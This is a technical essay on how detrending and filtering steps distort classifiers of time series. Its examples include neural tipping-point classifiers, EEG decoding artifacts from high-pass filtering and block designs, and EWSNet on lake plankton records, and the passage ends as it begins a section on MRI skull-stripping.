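Near the ends of the series, a filter has too few neighbouring points on one side. The rows of S change there, and so do the results above that relied on symmetry. With a Lowess span of 0.2, this affects the first and last tenth of the series. As a result, even a stationary series yields residuals that are not quite stationary.

A plain weighted average is more obviously wrong at the end of a series. All of the last point's neighbours lie in the past, so on a rising trend the average comes out too low. For a straight trend, the error is 0.8s times the slope. If s is 37 points and the trend climbs one unit per 100 points, the last residual is about 0.30 too high and the first about 0.30 too low. Software that extends the series by reflecting it at the end gives the same error. Part of the trend the analyst wanted to remove therefore remains at both ends, and the last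 stretch matters most to anyone looking for a warning.

Because lowess fits a line instead of taking an average, it follows a straight trend correctly right up to the last point. However, it also fits the noise more closely there. It still uses 100 neighbours, so at the last point it goes back 99 steps and fits the line to data from one side only. The last value then contributes about 6% of its own trend estimate, compared with under 2% for a value in the middle.

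Neither filter follows a curved trend accurately. In a fold bifurcation, the stable state, √μ, falls ever more steeply as μ approaches zero. If a noiseless trend falls from 1 to 0 in this way over 500 points, a Lowess filter with a span of 0.2 overestimates the trend at the last point by about 0.10, and a Gaussian filter with a bandwidth of 0.20 overestimates it by about 0.22. The residuals therefore end in a dip caused by both the real decline and the filter. In practice, noise tips most systems before μ reaches zero, so the dip would be smaller.

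### Does the choice matter with real data?

Researchers who simulate a system can avoid most of these traces by running it many times and subtracting the average across runs, which requires no smoothing over time. A real lake or epidemic provides only one run, so, as Southall and colleagues explain, Gaussian detrending substitutes an average over time for the average across runs. This substitution assumes that the series is stationary, but researchers use it on series they suspect are approaching a transition.

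Economists argued about the consequences of filtering long before anyone trained a network on residuals. To study business cycles, they split output, employment and similar series into a trend and a cycle. For years the standard tool was the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which picks a trend by trading off closeness to the data against smoothness. With its usual setting for quarterly data, it halves the amplitude of waves about ten years long. Fabio Canova tried other respectable filters on the same series and got different "facts" about the cycle. In *Detrending and business cycle facts*, a reply to a critic, Canova (1998) recalls having expected much more agreement, at least between filters that extract cycles of similar length. The findings for consumption and investment were broadly robust, but those for hours worked and average productivity were not.

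The critic, Burnside, thought that economists who know that filters differ needn't worry about any of this, and that a formal test could still tell a good theory from a bad one if theory and data went through the same filter. Canova answered that published papers still described their results as insensitive to detrending, and that Burnside's demonstration assumed one of the competing models to be true. Both have a point, because using the same filter makes the comparison fair, but a property of the filtered series still may not be a property of the economy.

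Switching detrending methods can change the residuals slightly or substantially. In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) tested warning indicators on the second waves of COVID-19 in ten countries and regions. They first detrended Luxembourg's active cases with a Gaussian filter, a moving average and an ARIMA model. The residuals from the Gaussian filter had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the moving average, but only 0.23 with those from the ARIMA model. An ARIMA model predicts each value from recent changes and recent errors, so its residuals are forecasting errors. A model that fits well removes much of the short-term correlation along with the trend.

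Although the residuals had little in common, the variance rose before Luxembourg's second wave with either method, and about as steadily. In Austria, however, the skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, rose after Gaussian filtering and fell after ARIMA was applied to the same cases. Across the six outbreaks that best met the theory's assumptions, the area under the ROC curve for variance was 0.67 with the Gaussian filter and 0.71 with ARIMA. For skewness it was 0.47 with the Gaussian filter, just below chance, and 0.55 with ARIMA, just above it. Six outbreaks are too few to rank the methods.

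Proverbio and colleagues also restricted every filter to past data, as a working surveillance system must. Each point is then the last in the series when its smoothed value is calculated, so the distortions at the end of a series affect every point.

Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) also found a reversal in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, which analysed eight laboratory populations of water fleas exposed to a gut parasite. Four stayed at 10°C, too cold for the parasite to spread. The other four warmed by half a degree every fifteen days and reached the predicted epidemic threshold of 12°C on day 60. The researchers computed ten indicators on the raw data and again after Gaussian detrending. Detrending inflated the indicators' trends and reversed their direction. The researchers took this as a sign that detrending had introduced artificial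 patterns, so they based their conclusions on the raw data.

They reasoned that a short experiment without seasons has no outside trend to remove. That is a fair argument, but the disagreement alone could not show which version was right, because a real rise in infections can also inflate an indicator computed on raw data. The short record probably made things worse. Sampling every third day gave about twenty points before the threshold, and in a series that short, most filters wide enough to be useful are always near an end. The raw data also had a problem, with warnings appearing nearly as often in the cold populations as in the warming ones.

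*Training LSTM-neural networks on early warning signals of declining cooperation*, a 2020 study of cooperation games, detrended its simulated series with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a polynomial to a sliding window. In its tests, neither the window's length nor the polynomial's order influenced the traditional indicators. But a network could still receive different data when the indicators agree, because two filters can leave nearly the same lag-1 autocorrelation and very different slow waves, as the sums for ρ = 0.5 show.

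*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* included a machine-learning method in its comparison. The study tested five kinds of warning method with every combination of four ways of treating the trend (none, a straight line, local regression and a Gaussian filter) and four ways of treating the seasons. Each kind did best with a different combination. To show the methods at their best, the researchers chose the combinations that most often gave the right answer for lakes that did change state. They did not consider false alarms in lakes that stayed the same when making this choice.

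## How can a filter applied to every class become a training signal?

Bury and colleagues put every simulated series through the same Lowess filter, whether or not it was heading for a bifurcation. Recognising the filter would therefore not help a network identify a series' class. Yet the classifier's output changed with the filter, so the filter must have indirectly shaped what the network learned.

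### What counts as a shortcut

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition. They split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. If y is the label, the spurious part satisfies two conditions:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

So during training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it carries none once the model is in use. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes a collection of bird photographs in which only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature. A network can sort that collection by looking for the signature, but it will then fail on unsigned photographs.

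Now let the spurious part be F, which is 1 if a series has gone through the Lowess filter and 0 if not. F is always 1 in the tipping-point training set, so knowing F does not change the probability of any class. The first condition therefore fails, and the filter's presence is not a shortcut.

A uniform filter can't add information about the class, because the residual series is computed only from the raw series. This follows from the data-processing inequality. But the filter can weaken some clues more than others, and it can shift the values that separate one class from another.

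### Trends that the filter only partly removes

In the training library, conditions stayed fixed in the null series and moved steadily in the forced ones, so any sign of drift meant that a bifurcation was coming. Outside the library, many systems drift without tipping, so drift nearly meets both requirements of the definition. Detrending should remove the drift, but no filter removes it perfectly, and what remains differs between the classes.

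The fold shows this best. Its stable state is x = √μ, so if μ falls steadily from 1 to 0, the stable state loses 5% of its starting value in the first tenth of the run and 32% in the last tenth, because √0.1 is about 0.32. Before a transcritical bifurcation, the stable state is x = μ, which loses 10% of its starting value in every tenth. In a null series, the stable state doesn't move.

Only the curved decline leaves a dip at the end of the Lowess residuals. The size of the dip depends on how close to the bifurcation the run gets before noise ends it. The table gives the dip for a noiseless fold that starts at a height of 1, with 500 points and a Lowess span of 0.2.

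| Share of the distance in μ still left at the end | Share of the fall in the last tenth | Dip at the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 26% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.01 |

Whether a network could detect such a dip depends on the noise. Bury and colleagues drew noise amplitudes of around 0.01 and then adjusted them for each system. Without the adjustment, a fold with 1% of the distance left fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the dip is more than twice as large. With 5% left, the dip is about as large as an ordinary fluctuation, which makes it a negligible clue.

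The steepening decline comes from the fold, but the filter determines how much of it reaches the network, so changing the filter changes what this clue means. If a system declines in a straight line from 1 to 0 and never tips, a Gaussian filter with a bandwidth of 0.20 leaves its last residual about 0.06 too low, which is within the range that a fold leaves after Lowess. A network that had learned to associate a final dip with a fold might then give a false alarm. It might also avoid the mistake, because the Gaussian filter also leaves the first residual too high, which Lowess does not do to a fold.

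Simpler statistical methods have a similar weakness. *Lsn Model Considerations* (2015), a research note on choosing between models of stable and changing systems, points out that if the changing-system model includes a moving mean, a change in the mean alone can be enough for that model to be chosen. The note is also critical of detrending and calls the choice of method rather arbitrary.

A network may even rely on what remains of a trend rather than on the recovery rate. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn a spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the relevant one, or when the relevant one is noisier. The recovery rate is noisy when estimated from a few hundred points.

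### A threshold learned from filtered data

A filter can also mislead a classifier whose only feature is valid. For example, a toy classifier might measure the share of a series' variance in waves longer than 100 points. Critical slowing down raises this share.

Let the null series be AR(1) processes with ρ = 0.5, and let AR(1) processes with ρ = 0.9 stand in for systems near a tipping point. (In a real forced series ρ would rise over time, but a fixed value keeps the sums simple.) The AR(1) spectrum and the two filters' transfer functions give these average shares:

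| Preparation | Null series, ρ = 0.5 | Near tipping, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 34% |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 0.20 | 2.0% | 14% |
| Lowess, span 0.20 | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Suppose the toy classifier trains only on Lowess residuals and puts its threshold halfway between the two classes, at 1.9%. It does well on new Lowess residuals. But an unfiltered null series measures 6%, about three times the threshold, so the classifier predicts a tipping point. It misclassifies ordinary slow variation, which any series with a little memory has, as critical slowing down. After the Gaussian filter, the same series falls almost exactly on the threshold.

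The toy classifier's three results match those of the real classifier in Dablander and Bury's letter for the same ρ and filter settings. But the match is partly luck. If the series near tipping had ρ = 0.95, their share after Lowess would be 6.7%, the threshold would move to 3.6%, and the toy classifier would get the Gaussian case right, though it would still raise a false alarm on unfiltered data. These shares are also averages. Only five wavelengths of 100 points or more fit a whole number of times into a 500-point record, so the share in any one series can be far from the average.

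The feature itself is sound. In every row of the table, the share near tipping is more than five times the share in the null series, and a threshold of 20% would work well for unfiltered data. The toy classifier has learned a real sign of slowing down, so by the formal definition it hasn't learned a shortcut, but its cut-off is valid for only one filter. The two classes also keep their ranking when the filter changes, so a ROC curve could look excellent while a user with one record got a false alarm.

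A network has many features and no single visible threshold, but some training sets come close to the toy example. *Training LSTM-neural networks on early warning signals of declining cooperation*, a study of simulated cooperation games, used lag-1 autocorrelation to define the labels in one of its two training sets. Stretches of 500 steps counted as approaching a transition if the value was above 0.4, and as not approaching one if it was below 0.1. In an AR(1) process, differencing lowers an autocorrelation of 0.5 to −0.25, which would move the series from the range of one class to the range of the other. The researchers detrended their series partly to stop the network from learning superficial features such as the overall trend.

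### Inputs that training never covered

That training set also contained no stretches with an autocorrelation between 0.1 and 0.4, so training did not determine the network's output in that range. Training a network on residuals leaves a similar gap where unfiltered series lie.

The gap matters because of how the network learns. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Training changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so if no training input contains a certain pattern, the weights' response to that pattern keeps its random starting value. Lowess residuals contain no constant levels or straight lines, which are two of the 500 independent patterns in a short series, and almost none of the slowest waves. An unfiltered series contains all of these, and the network responds to them partly with leftover random weights.

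Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked this out for a small network in which only the first layer learns. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions, the training data leave ℓ of them empty, and k of the m neurons are active. Then the slope of the output in the empty directions is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, reduces the effect.

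For a detrended series this guarantee is weak. If we count a constant level and waves of 200 points or more as empty, ℓ is about 5 out of 500. With half the neurons active, the guarantee is only that the slope is at least 0.05 with a probability of at least 27%. The tipping-point classifier also starts with a convolutional layer, which processes short stretches of the series. A short stretch of a residual series often stays above or below zero, so that layer does receive something like a constant level during training. Any untrained response would have to come from how later layers combine distant stretches.

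A lack of training doesn't necessarily make the output erratic either. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs grew less like the training data, the outputs usually, though not always, drifted towards one constant answer, close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the proportion of each class in the training set. The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the network's fixed terms dominated the output.

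If the four tipping-point classes were equally common in training, such a drift would give each a probability of 25%, so an unfamiliar series would get a 75% probability of some bifurcation, without favoring any one type. But in the letter's results, the classifier gave the more specific wrong answer on the unfiltered series, even though that series was less like the training data than the Gaussian residuals were.

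Leftover random weights don't explain the specific answer very well either. Averaging twenty networks should cancel much of the weights' effect, but not the effect of a threshold the networks share. The toy classifier's mistake therefore seems a more likely explanation than an arbitrary response, though only an experiment could settle it.

### When each class has its own preparation

A filter's role as a training signal is easy to explain if the classes go through different filters. Suppose one laboratory supplies the null series after Lowess filtering, and another supplies the forced series after Gaussian filtering. F then varies with the label, and a network can use it. Even if every series came from the same AR(1) process with ρ = 0.5, the average share of slow variance would be 0.4% in one class and 2.0% in the other. A user who later applies one filter to every series breaks the link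 between F and the label, so the filter signature meets both conditions of the formal definition of a shortcut.

Bury and colleagues avoided this with their filter, but another preparation step may have treated the classes differently. Their program looked for abrupt jumps and cut them away, and most of those jumps must have been in forced series. If the program sometimes cut a few points late, the start of a jump would remain at the end of some forced series and almost no null ones. Nobody has reported checking for this, so it is only a possibility.

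Preparing the classes differently can also affect a test. The researchers linearly interpolated the records of past climate changes to make the measurements evenly spaced. The null series for that test were AR(1) simulations, which needed no interpolation. Interpolated points lie on straight lines between their neighbours, so the two groups differed in a way unrelated to tipping.

### How much the evidence establishes

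Bury and colleagues had not analysed which features their network used, and neither the later letter nor the reply identified them. A misplaced threshold is the most plausible explanation for the false alarm because it needs no further assumptions. The network trained on series with hardly any slow variation, then received one with much more. The random series in the letter had no trend, so an imperfectly removed trend can't have caused the false alarm directly. It may have contributed indirectly if a random swing near the end of the unfiltered series resembled the dip that a fold leaves. Untrained responses could also have added to the error. The three explanations are compatible, but a researcher could test them by varying the filter's strength, the shape of the trend and the random starting weights separately, because they predict different results.

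### Why a held-out test finds none of this

The held-out test was large enough. A score of 84% on 5,000 series has a sampling error of only about half a percentage point. Testing on five million series would have reduced that error, but every series would still have been filtered.

Each mechanism passes a test on held-out series that went through the same filter. A trend remnant predicts the class in those series as it did in training. A threshold at 1.9% still works because the filter has removed their slow variation too. Random responses to missing patterns have no effect when the test series also lack those patterns. Cross-validation has the same limit because it rotates the held-out portion through the same filtered dataset. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) notes that a held-out estimate is a guide to new data only if the underlying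 distribution stays the same.

Researchers who choose a model by its score on ordinary test problems can even end up with the more fragile one. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't change how they perform. A model given all the usual features had an R² (the share of variation it explained) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model given only features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. All the inputs had gone through the same normalisation, which removed only some of the irrelevant information.

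### Leakage, confounding and adversarial perturbation

Researchers distinguish several related faults, and the remedy depends on which one a model has. The broadest is leakage, which *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from collecting, sampling or preprocessing the data. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for machine learning in science, defines it similarly and gives the example of normalising training and test data together, which lets information about the test data into training.

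The Lowess filter did not do this, because it worked on one series at a time. Sasse and colleagues explain that preparation confined to a single sample keeps training and test data separate. The filter would leak in another way if someone filtered a whole record and then tested the classifier on the first half, because it uses later points to estimate earlier parts of the trend. If researchers collect new series and prepare them with the usual filter, a score inflated by ordinary leakage will fall, but a score that depends on the filter will not.

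Whether this case counts as leakage is arguable. Kapoor and Narayanan's categories of leakage include a test set that doesn't come from the distribution the scientific claim is about, but they treat a failure to carry over to a different population as a related, distinct limitation. The held-out test was fair if the claim is that the classifier works on Lowess residuals. If the claim covers residuals in general, the test set was too narrow and the case fits their category. The second reading fits the original paper's broad claims better, although the usual fix for leakage, a cleaner split, would not have helped.

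A confounder must vary with both the inputs and the label. Sasse and colleagues give the example of age in brain scans, since age changes the brain and raises the risk of Parkinson's disease. A filter applied to every series doesn't vary, so it can't be a confounder, and a statistical correction would have nothing to estimate. With two laboratories, the laboratory determines the filter and is associated with the label, which makes the laboratory the confounder. A network detects the laboratory through the filter's signature.

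An adversarial perturbation is a usually small change that someone searches for because it makes a particular network fail. The single-pixel attack that Bauch and Anand chose for comparison is an example. Changing the filter involves no such search, and the resulting change isn't especially small. In the letter's series, the trend that Lowess subtracts has a typical height of about a fifth of the series' standard deviation.

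How well the comparison holds depends on the mechanism. It is strongest for inputs that training never covered, since Melamed and colleagues attribute adversarial perturbations to the same leftover random weights. Even there, an attacker has far more directions to exploit in images. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 153 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, so the data barely vary in about four-fifths of the directions. In a Lowess-filtered series of 500 points, that share is around 1%.

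The comparison with a pixel attack fails for a misplaced threshold because the threshold's error is systematic. It pushes null series with ordinary memory in the same direction, and a researcher who knows both filters can predict it by hand. A pixel attack also leaves the evidence for a cat almost untouched, so the right answer and its confidence stay the same, whereas a filter can remove evidence of slowing down, which should make even an ideal classifier less certain.

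## Where else has the filtering of time series misled a classifier?

The best-documented cases outside tipping points come from brain research. Electroencephalography (EEG) records tiny voltages through electrodes on the scalp. In decoding, researchers train classifiers to infer from these recordings what a person saw, heard or did. The voltages also drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the task, such as changes in the skin under an electrode. Laboratories traditionally correct for the drift with a high-pass filter, which removes waves slower than a chosen cut-off and so does much the same job as detrending. A cut-off of 0.1 Hz removes waves longer than ten seconds.

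### A brain response before its time

In their 2019 preprint *High-pass filtering artifacts in multivariate classification of neural time series data*, van Driel, Olivers and Fahrenfort tested high-pass filtering on real and simulated EEG from a memory experiment. People in such experiments often hold something in mind for several seconds, and researchers can train a separate classifier for each moment to see when brain activity carries the remembered information. With cut-offs as low as 0.1 Hz, classifiers scored significantly above chance at times when the information could not have come from brain activity. The published version (2021) found the same effect at 0.05 Hz.

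This happens because a filter computes each output value from many raw values. As de Cheveigné and Nelken explain in *Filters* (2019), an event at one moment then changes the output at others. Researchers often run a filter forwards and then backwards so that it doesn't delay the signal, but this makes the event change the output at earlier moments too.

For example, a simple high-pass filter subtracts from each value the average of the ten seconds centred on it, which halves the height of waves of about 0.06 Hz. Suppose that pictures of faces raise the voltage at one electrode by 10 microvolts for one second, and pictures of houses have no effect.

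1. The face response raises every ten-second average that contains all of it by 1 microvolt.
2. Those averages belong to every moment from four seconds before the response starts to four seconds after it ends.
3. Subtracting them leaves 9 microvolts during the response and −1 microvolt at the other moments in that range.
4. House trials stay at zero throughout, so the two classes now differ four seconds before the brain responds to anything.

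A person looking at single trials would never notice a difference of 1 microvolt. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, the best threshold at that electrode gives only 52% accuracy. But a classifier that combined 64 electrodes, each with the same small difference and its own independent noise, would reach 66%. Real electrodes share some of their noise, so the true figure would differ, but combining electrodes is how a classifier can decode convincingly from an artifact too small to see.

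The filter can't add information about the picture, but it copies some of it to the wrong times. The early decoding will also appear in held-out data, because the filter distorts new face trials in the same way. The classifier's score is accurate, but it doesn't show that the brain was already processing the picture. Although the laboratory processes every trial the same way, the artifact varies with the label because the filter produces it from a response that only one class has.

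The artifact also has the opposite sign to the response. A classifier trained during the response learns to associate higher voltage with faces. If researchers apply it to an earlier moment, when face trials have the lower voltage, it will be wrong more often than chance. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* (Sandhaeger and Siegel, 2023) suggests that this may largely explain why many studies find below-chance accuracy when they train a classifier at one time and test it at another. Researchers unaware of the artifact might take such a reversal as a sign that the brain had changed how it represented the picture.

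Baseline correction, another routine step, can hide the evidence. Researchers subtract the average voltage just before the stimulus from the whole trial. In the example, that average is −1 microvolt for faces, so the correction adds 1 microvolt throughout the trial. This removes the early difference but creates a false one of 1 microvolt, starting five seconds after the response ends, where the filter had left no error. Van Driel and colleagues warn about this displacement, which matters most in long trials.

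Researchers were arguing about high-pass filters before classifiers were common in this field, when most studies looked at averaged responses. A study quoted in Discover's *Oh no. Another worrying methods problem for neuroscience, this time for electrophysiologists* found that 80 of 185 relevant publications had used cut-offs above 0.1 Hz. Some researchers defended the filter. According to *On high-pass filter artifacts (they're real) and baseline correction*, a reply to one such defence, the defenders argued that filtering should replace baseline correction and that the data used to demonstrate the artifacts had too little slow noise to show the filter's benefits. The second point is reasonable, because a filter will look bad on recordings that hardly need it.

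Van Driel and colleagues' alternative is to detrend with the events masked out. The analyst fits a smooth curve only to the stretches between events, then subtracts it from the whole recording. If the mask covers the face response, the response doesn't affect the fit, so subtracting the curve doesn't spread the response to other times. *Phase separation of competing memories along the human hippocampal theta rhythm*, a later memory study, took 15 seconds either side of each cue and masked everything from one second before the cue to four seconds after it. It then removed a straight line from the whole stretch, fitted a 30th-order polynomial to the unmasked part, and subtracted the polynomial.

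The mask is necessary, because van Driel and colleagues found that ordinary robust detrending, which limits the influence of outlying points but doesn't mask the events, also displaced the signal. But the curve has no data to follow inside the mask, so a flexible one can stray from the true trend there. A response that outlasts the mask would also spread again. Van Driel and colleagues think that strong signals in clean recordings may need no filtering or detrending.

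### Forty kinds of picture in forty blocks

The opposite error produced a result that Spampinato and colleagues published in 2017. They reported that a neural network could tell from half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people had each seen 2,000 photographs, 50 of each kind. All 50 photographs of a kind appeared in a single 25-second block, followed by a ten-second blank screen. The researchers then divided the trials from each block between the training and test sets.

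Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that the network was recognising the block instead of the picture. Slow drift gives each electrode a voltage level that hardly changes over 25 seconds but differs between blocks. Together, the levels at 128 electrodes identify the block, and therefore the kind of object, because each block contained only one kind.

The original article described a filter that should have removed the drift. When Li and colleagues asked about it, the original researchers said the description was a misprint and they hadn't applied the filter. The released code reached about 93% accuracy on the released data. High-pass filtering at 5, 10 or 14 Hz lowered this to between 30% and 32%. Even without filtering, accuracy fell to chance when Li and colleagues trained on five people and tested on the sixth. The network could also reach 93% from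 a single millisecond of unfiltered data, which is far too short to contain the course of a brain response.

They also recorded new data from one person, who saw the same photographs once in blocks and once in random order. Every classifier scored at chance on the random-order recording. Then they gave each block of that recording its own arbitrary label, although each block contained a mixture of objects. Accuracy rose to nearly perfect without filtering, so the classifiers could identify the block without relying on what the pictures showed.

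The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that they had accidentally used unfiltered data and that the drift had inflated their result, but denied that drift explained all of it. Using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, their best network still scored 48.8%.

They supported this with a control that used EEG recorded during the blank screens between blocks. If the classifier relied on slow drift, it should assign this EEG to the block just before or just after it. It did so between 4% and 9% of the time, against the 5% expected by chance. This is good evidence against a simple drift in voltage but weaker evidence against other block effects, because a blank screen also changes what the eyes and brain are doing, and that alone could stop the classifier from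 matching the EEG to a neighbouring block.

Palazzo and colleagues also blamed Li's experiment. Li's sessions ran for over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, while the original sessions each contained about four minutes of pictures. They argued that bored people stop paying attention, so their recordings contain little besides drift. They also objected to Li analysing each person separately, because drift differs between people and is less useful to a classifier when their data are pooled. To test these objections, they repeated the random-order experiment in an 11.5-minute session and ran the same type of network that Li had used. All the data in the table went through a filter that kept roughly 14 to 70 Hz. Li's figures come from the later published version of the critique, as Palazzo and colleagues report them.

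| Data | One kind of object per block, true labels | Random order, arbitrary block labels |
|---|---|---|
| Li, each person separately | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Palazzo, each person separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo, six people pooled | 26.9% | 15.5% |

Meaningless labels were as easy to decode as real ones in Li's data. They were harder to decode in Palazzo's data, which fits the claim that the pictures contributed something. But the two columns come from different recordings, with half as many pictures in the second, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure that contribution. Accuracy on the meaningless labels was also still well above chance, at 19.6%. When the pictures were shown in random order and given their true labels, Palazzo and colleagues got chance results too, which they attributed to the rapid mixture of pictures suppressing the brain's response.

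In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier on recordings that contained no brain activity. They attached electrodes to ten watermelons, recorded each for more than an hour, and labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had been shown 40 kinds of picture in blocks. A simple network predicted these false labels with 88.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 69.8% when the same false labels were applied to recordings from ten people who had been listening to speech.

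Xu and colleagues also labelled the watermelon recordings to imitate an experiment on emotions, in which each of four classes had several separate blocks. Accuracy was 88.7% when training and test trials came from the same blocks, but fell to 24.7%, essentially chance, when they came from different blocks. The picture experiment doesn't allow that check, because each kind of object has only one block per person.

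Xu and colleagues' most damaging finding for Palazzo's defence was that any frequency band was enough for high accuracy. Palazzo and colleagues had argued that activity at 55 to 95 Hz changes too fast to identify a block. But the height of a fast wave can still change slowly. If a 60 Hz rhythm grows stronger over several minutes, a 55–95 Hz filter lets that slow change through. Earlier studies that Xu and colleagues cite had found that the strength of brain rhythms stays correlated for at least several hundred seconds.

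This doesn't prove that Palazzo's 48.8% came from the blocks, since Xu trained a separate network for each watermelon and each person. But Palazzo's test trials came from the same blocks as the training trials, so Palazzo's experiment can't show how much the pictures contributed. Recording a second session in the same block order wouldn't solve this. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), a follow-up to Li's critique, points out that the kind of object would still vary with the time since the session started.

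Drift affects every EEG recording, but here the order of presentation tied it to the label. This made drift a shortcut in the formal sense, and it no longer predicts the label when the pictures appear in random order. High-pass filtering removed the most obvious clue to which block a recording came from, but left others in place.

### Does higher accuracy mean a better view of the brain?

Researchers might choose preprocessing by trying every option and keeping the one that decodes best. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* (Kessler, Enge and Skeide, 2025) compares 2,592 combinations of preprocessing steps on recordings of 40 people, covering seven kinds of brain response. The study used EEGNet, a neural network, on whole trials and a simpler classifier on each moment separately. Every task had two classes. EEGNet's median accuracy ranged from about 57% for telling odd sounds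 from repeated ones to about 85% for telling people's mistakes from their correct responses.

Higher cut-offs for the high-pass filter consistently raised accuracy, and the best was around 0.5 Hz. Steps meant to remove eye movements, muscle activity and other artifacts generally lowered it. Someone who chose preprocessing steps by accuracy alone would therefore tend to filter strongly and leave the artifacts in.

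Two of the tasks show why that would be a mistake. In one, people searched for a target on the left or right of a screen, and the classifier had to predict which side. People tend to glance towards a target, and eye movements produce voltages that the electrodes pick up. Removing those voltages lowered accuracy sharply. In the other, people pressed a button with the left or right hand, and removing muscle activity had a similar effect. In both tasks the artifact varied with the label, so a classifier could predict the label without using brain activity.

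The cleaning may also have removed some brain activity, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much the classifiers had relied on eyes and muscles. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their automatic method of choosing what to remove made the loss of brain activity more likely. They add that the source of the signal may matter less to someone building a device that people control with EEG. But a classifier that relies on hand muscles would be little help to a user who can't move their hands.

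The gain from high-pass filtering is harder to interpret, because the filter was the same for both classes. Some of the gain is probably genuine, since large drifts in a few trials can obscure small differences between the classes. But with some preprocessing combinations, especially high-scoring ones, the classifier also decoded the class during the baseline period, when there should have been nothing to decode. Linear detrending made baseline decoding more likely in most experiments, as did a 0.5 Hz high-pass filter in some. Kessler and colleagues suggest that one likely cause is filters spreading signals backwards in time, as van Driel and colleagues described. They recommend routinely running the classifier on the baseline period to check for this problem.

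EEGNet also performed well above average on data with no preprocessing. Kessler and colleagues attributed this to the network's flexibility, but those data still contained all the eye and muscle artifacts. They trained and tested a new classifier for each combination of preprocessing steps, so their results don't show how a classifier trained with one combination would perform on data prepared with another.

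### Warnings from nine lakes

Ecologists have come closer to that test. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* compared ways of detrending long plankton records from nine lakes. Four of its five kinds of warning method were statistical, using either one series at a time or several together. The fifth was EWSNet, a neural network built to predict tipping points. The researchers didn't retrain or fine-tune EWSNet for each detrending method, so the same network received data prepared in several ways, much as the classifier did in Dablander and Bury's letter.

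Subtracting a straight line worked best for the methods that used one series at a time, while a Gaussian filter worked best for EWSNet and the methods that combined several series. LOESS, a close relative of the Lowess filter, was never the best choice. In monthly data, the treatment of the seasons also mattered, and the five methods had four different best combinations of detrending and seasonal treatment.

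The differences were modest. Gaussian detrending raised EWSNet's odds of a correct answer enough to turn a 50% chance into about 55%. That may overstate the benefit, because the researchers ignored false alarms when choosing the settings, so a filter that only made the network raise more alarms would have scored better.

Scaling the data, another preparation step, had a much larger effect. The researchers used two versions of EWSNet, one trained on scaled data and one on unscaled data. The table gives the share of series in which each version predicted a tipping point.

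| Version and data | Series that tipped | Series that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, monthly | 92% | 80% |
| Unscaled, yearly | 88% | 94% |
| Scaled, monthly | 12% | 23% |
| Scaled, yearly | 8% | 3% |

The unscaled version raised the alarm for almost every series and the scaled version for almost none, and neither result depended much on whether the lake was about to tip. The unscaled version would look excellent if it were tested only on lakes that tipped. The scaling was the same for both groups of series, so the network couldn't use it to tell them apart. The scaling seems to have changed how readily the network raised an alarm, as a misplaced threshold would, without making it much better at detecting real transitions.

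EWSNet's creators recommend fine-tuning it on data that resemble the system under study. The lake researchers skipped this step because they wanted to test EWSNet as a general tool and could not easily produce suitable training data. They accept that this may explain its poor results. The correct answers were also uncertain, because the researchers had to infer from the records which lakes had tipped, and they call their classification a best guess.

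## Which preprocessing steps have misled classifiers of images and genomic data?

Researchers also routinely crop scans, resize and compress photographs, and adjust genetic data for differences between laboratories before training classifiers on them. Such steps have given classifiers unintended clues, and one contributed to the retraction of a prominent cancer paper.

### Brain scans without the skull

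A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head shows the skull, scalp, eyes and neck as well as the brain. Researchers often run a program that traces the edge of the brain and sets every point outside it to zero, a step called skull-stripping. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, widens the fluid-filled spaces inside it, and alters the contrast between grey and white matter. A good score on stripped scans does not show which of these changes a network uses.

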